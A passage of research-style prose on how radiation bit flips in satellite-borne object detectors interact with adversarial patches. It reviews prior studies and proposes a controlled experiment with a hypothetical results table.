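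Bhattacharjee, Moitra and Panda (2021), in *Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, found a similar effect with simulated memory errors and FGSM, the one-step gradient attack. They explain that the errors shift the boundaries between classes, so some perturbations no longer move an image into another class. But they chose the layers and error levels that worked best against the attack, and the attacker calculated the perturbations on a network without the errors. Accuracy on clean images also fell by about 3 to 7 points. Radiation can cause errors in any layer, whether or not they help, so these results show that random errors can weaken an attack, not that upsets in orbit usually would.

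*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) tested hardware faults and adversarial attacks together, but on a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. The faults set weights permanently to zero, which is quite different from a random bit flip.

A printed patch would probably be less sensitive to a few bit flips than a faint perturbation, for the same reason that some patches survive quantisation well. If only one in 20 sets of flips noticeably harms the detector, most of the others may also have little effect on how well the patch works.

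An attack could also pass for an ordinary fault. An operator who knows that upsets make the detector miss ships may not investigate one more missed ship. If the satellite still has the original image, the operator can reload the model and run it on that image again. If the detector then finds the ship, a fault in the model probably caused the miss. If it still misses the ship, the cause could be a pattern in the scene, a damaged camera or an ordinary weakness of the detector. Repeated passes would also help, because a damaged weight affects images of every port until the next reload, while a pattern affects only the ship that carries it.

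### A test of both together

The tools to test adversarial patches and bit flips together already exist. Researchers could take an 8-bit YOLOv5, design a patch on a fault-free copy, and use the open-source emulator of Wang, Qiu and colleagues to inject 0, 76 or 500 flips, which at the JASON-2 rate correspond to no time in orbit, one day and about a week. They should test each set of flips on the same images without a patch, with a random control patch, and with the designed patch. A plain coloured patch would be a useful second control.

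The detector should keep the confidence threshold that it would use in orbit, and the researchers should count missed objects, false alarms and hangs separately. Suppose they found these shares of ships detected:

| | No patch | Control patch | Designed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 90% | 80% | 40% |
| With faults | 70% | 60% | 30% |

With or without faults, the detector finds half as many ships with the designed patch as with the control patch. The gap between the two patches shrinks from 40 points without faults to 30 with them, which makes the attack look weaker, but only because the faults leave fewer ships for the patch to hide. A test that had no control patch, or that reported only the difference in points, could easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

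The number of fault sets matters more than the number of images, because one harmful bit flip can affect every image in a run. If 4.8% of sets are harmful, 100 sets would include about five of them and 500 would include about 24. The researchers could add more flips in the sensitive layers to study the harmful cases, as long as they reported those runs separately.

A second round of tests could add hot pixels, dark current and blur to the images, first without and then with faults in the model. A smaller test in a proton beam could then check the emulator's predictions. It could also include faults in control logic, which flipping bits in the model's memory doesn't reproduce.
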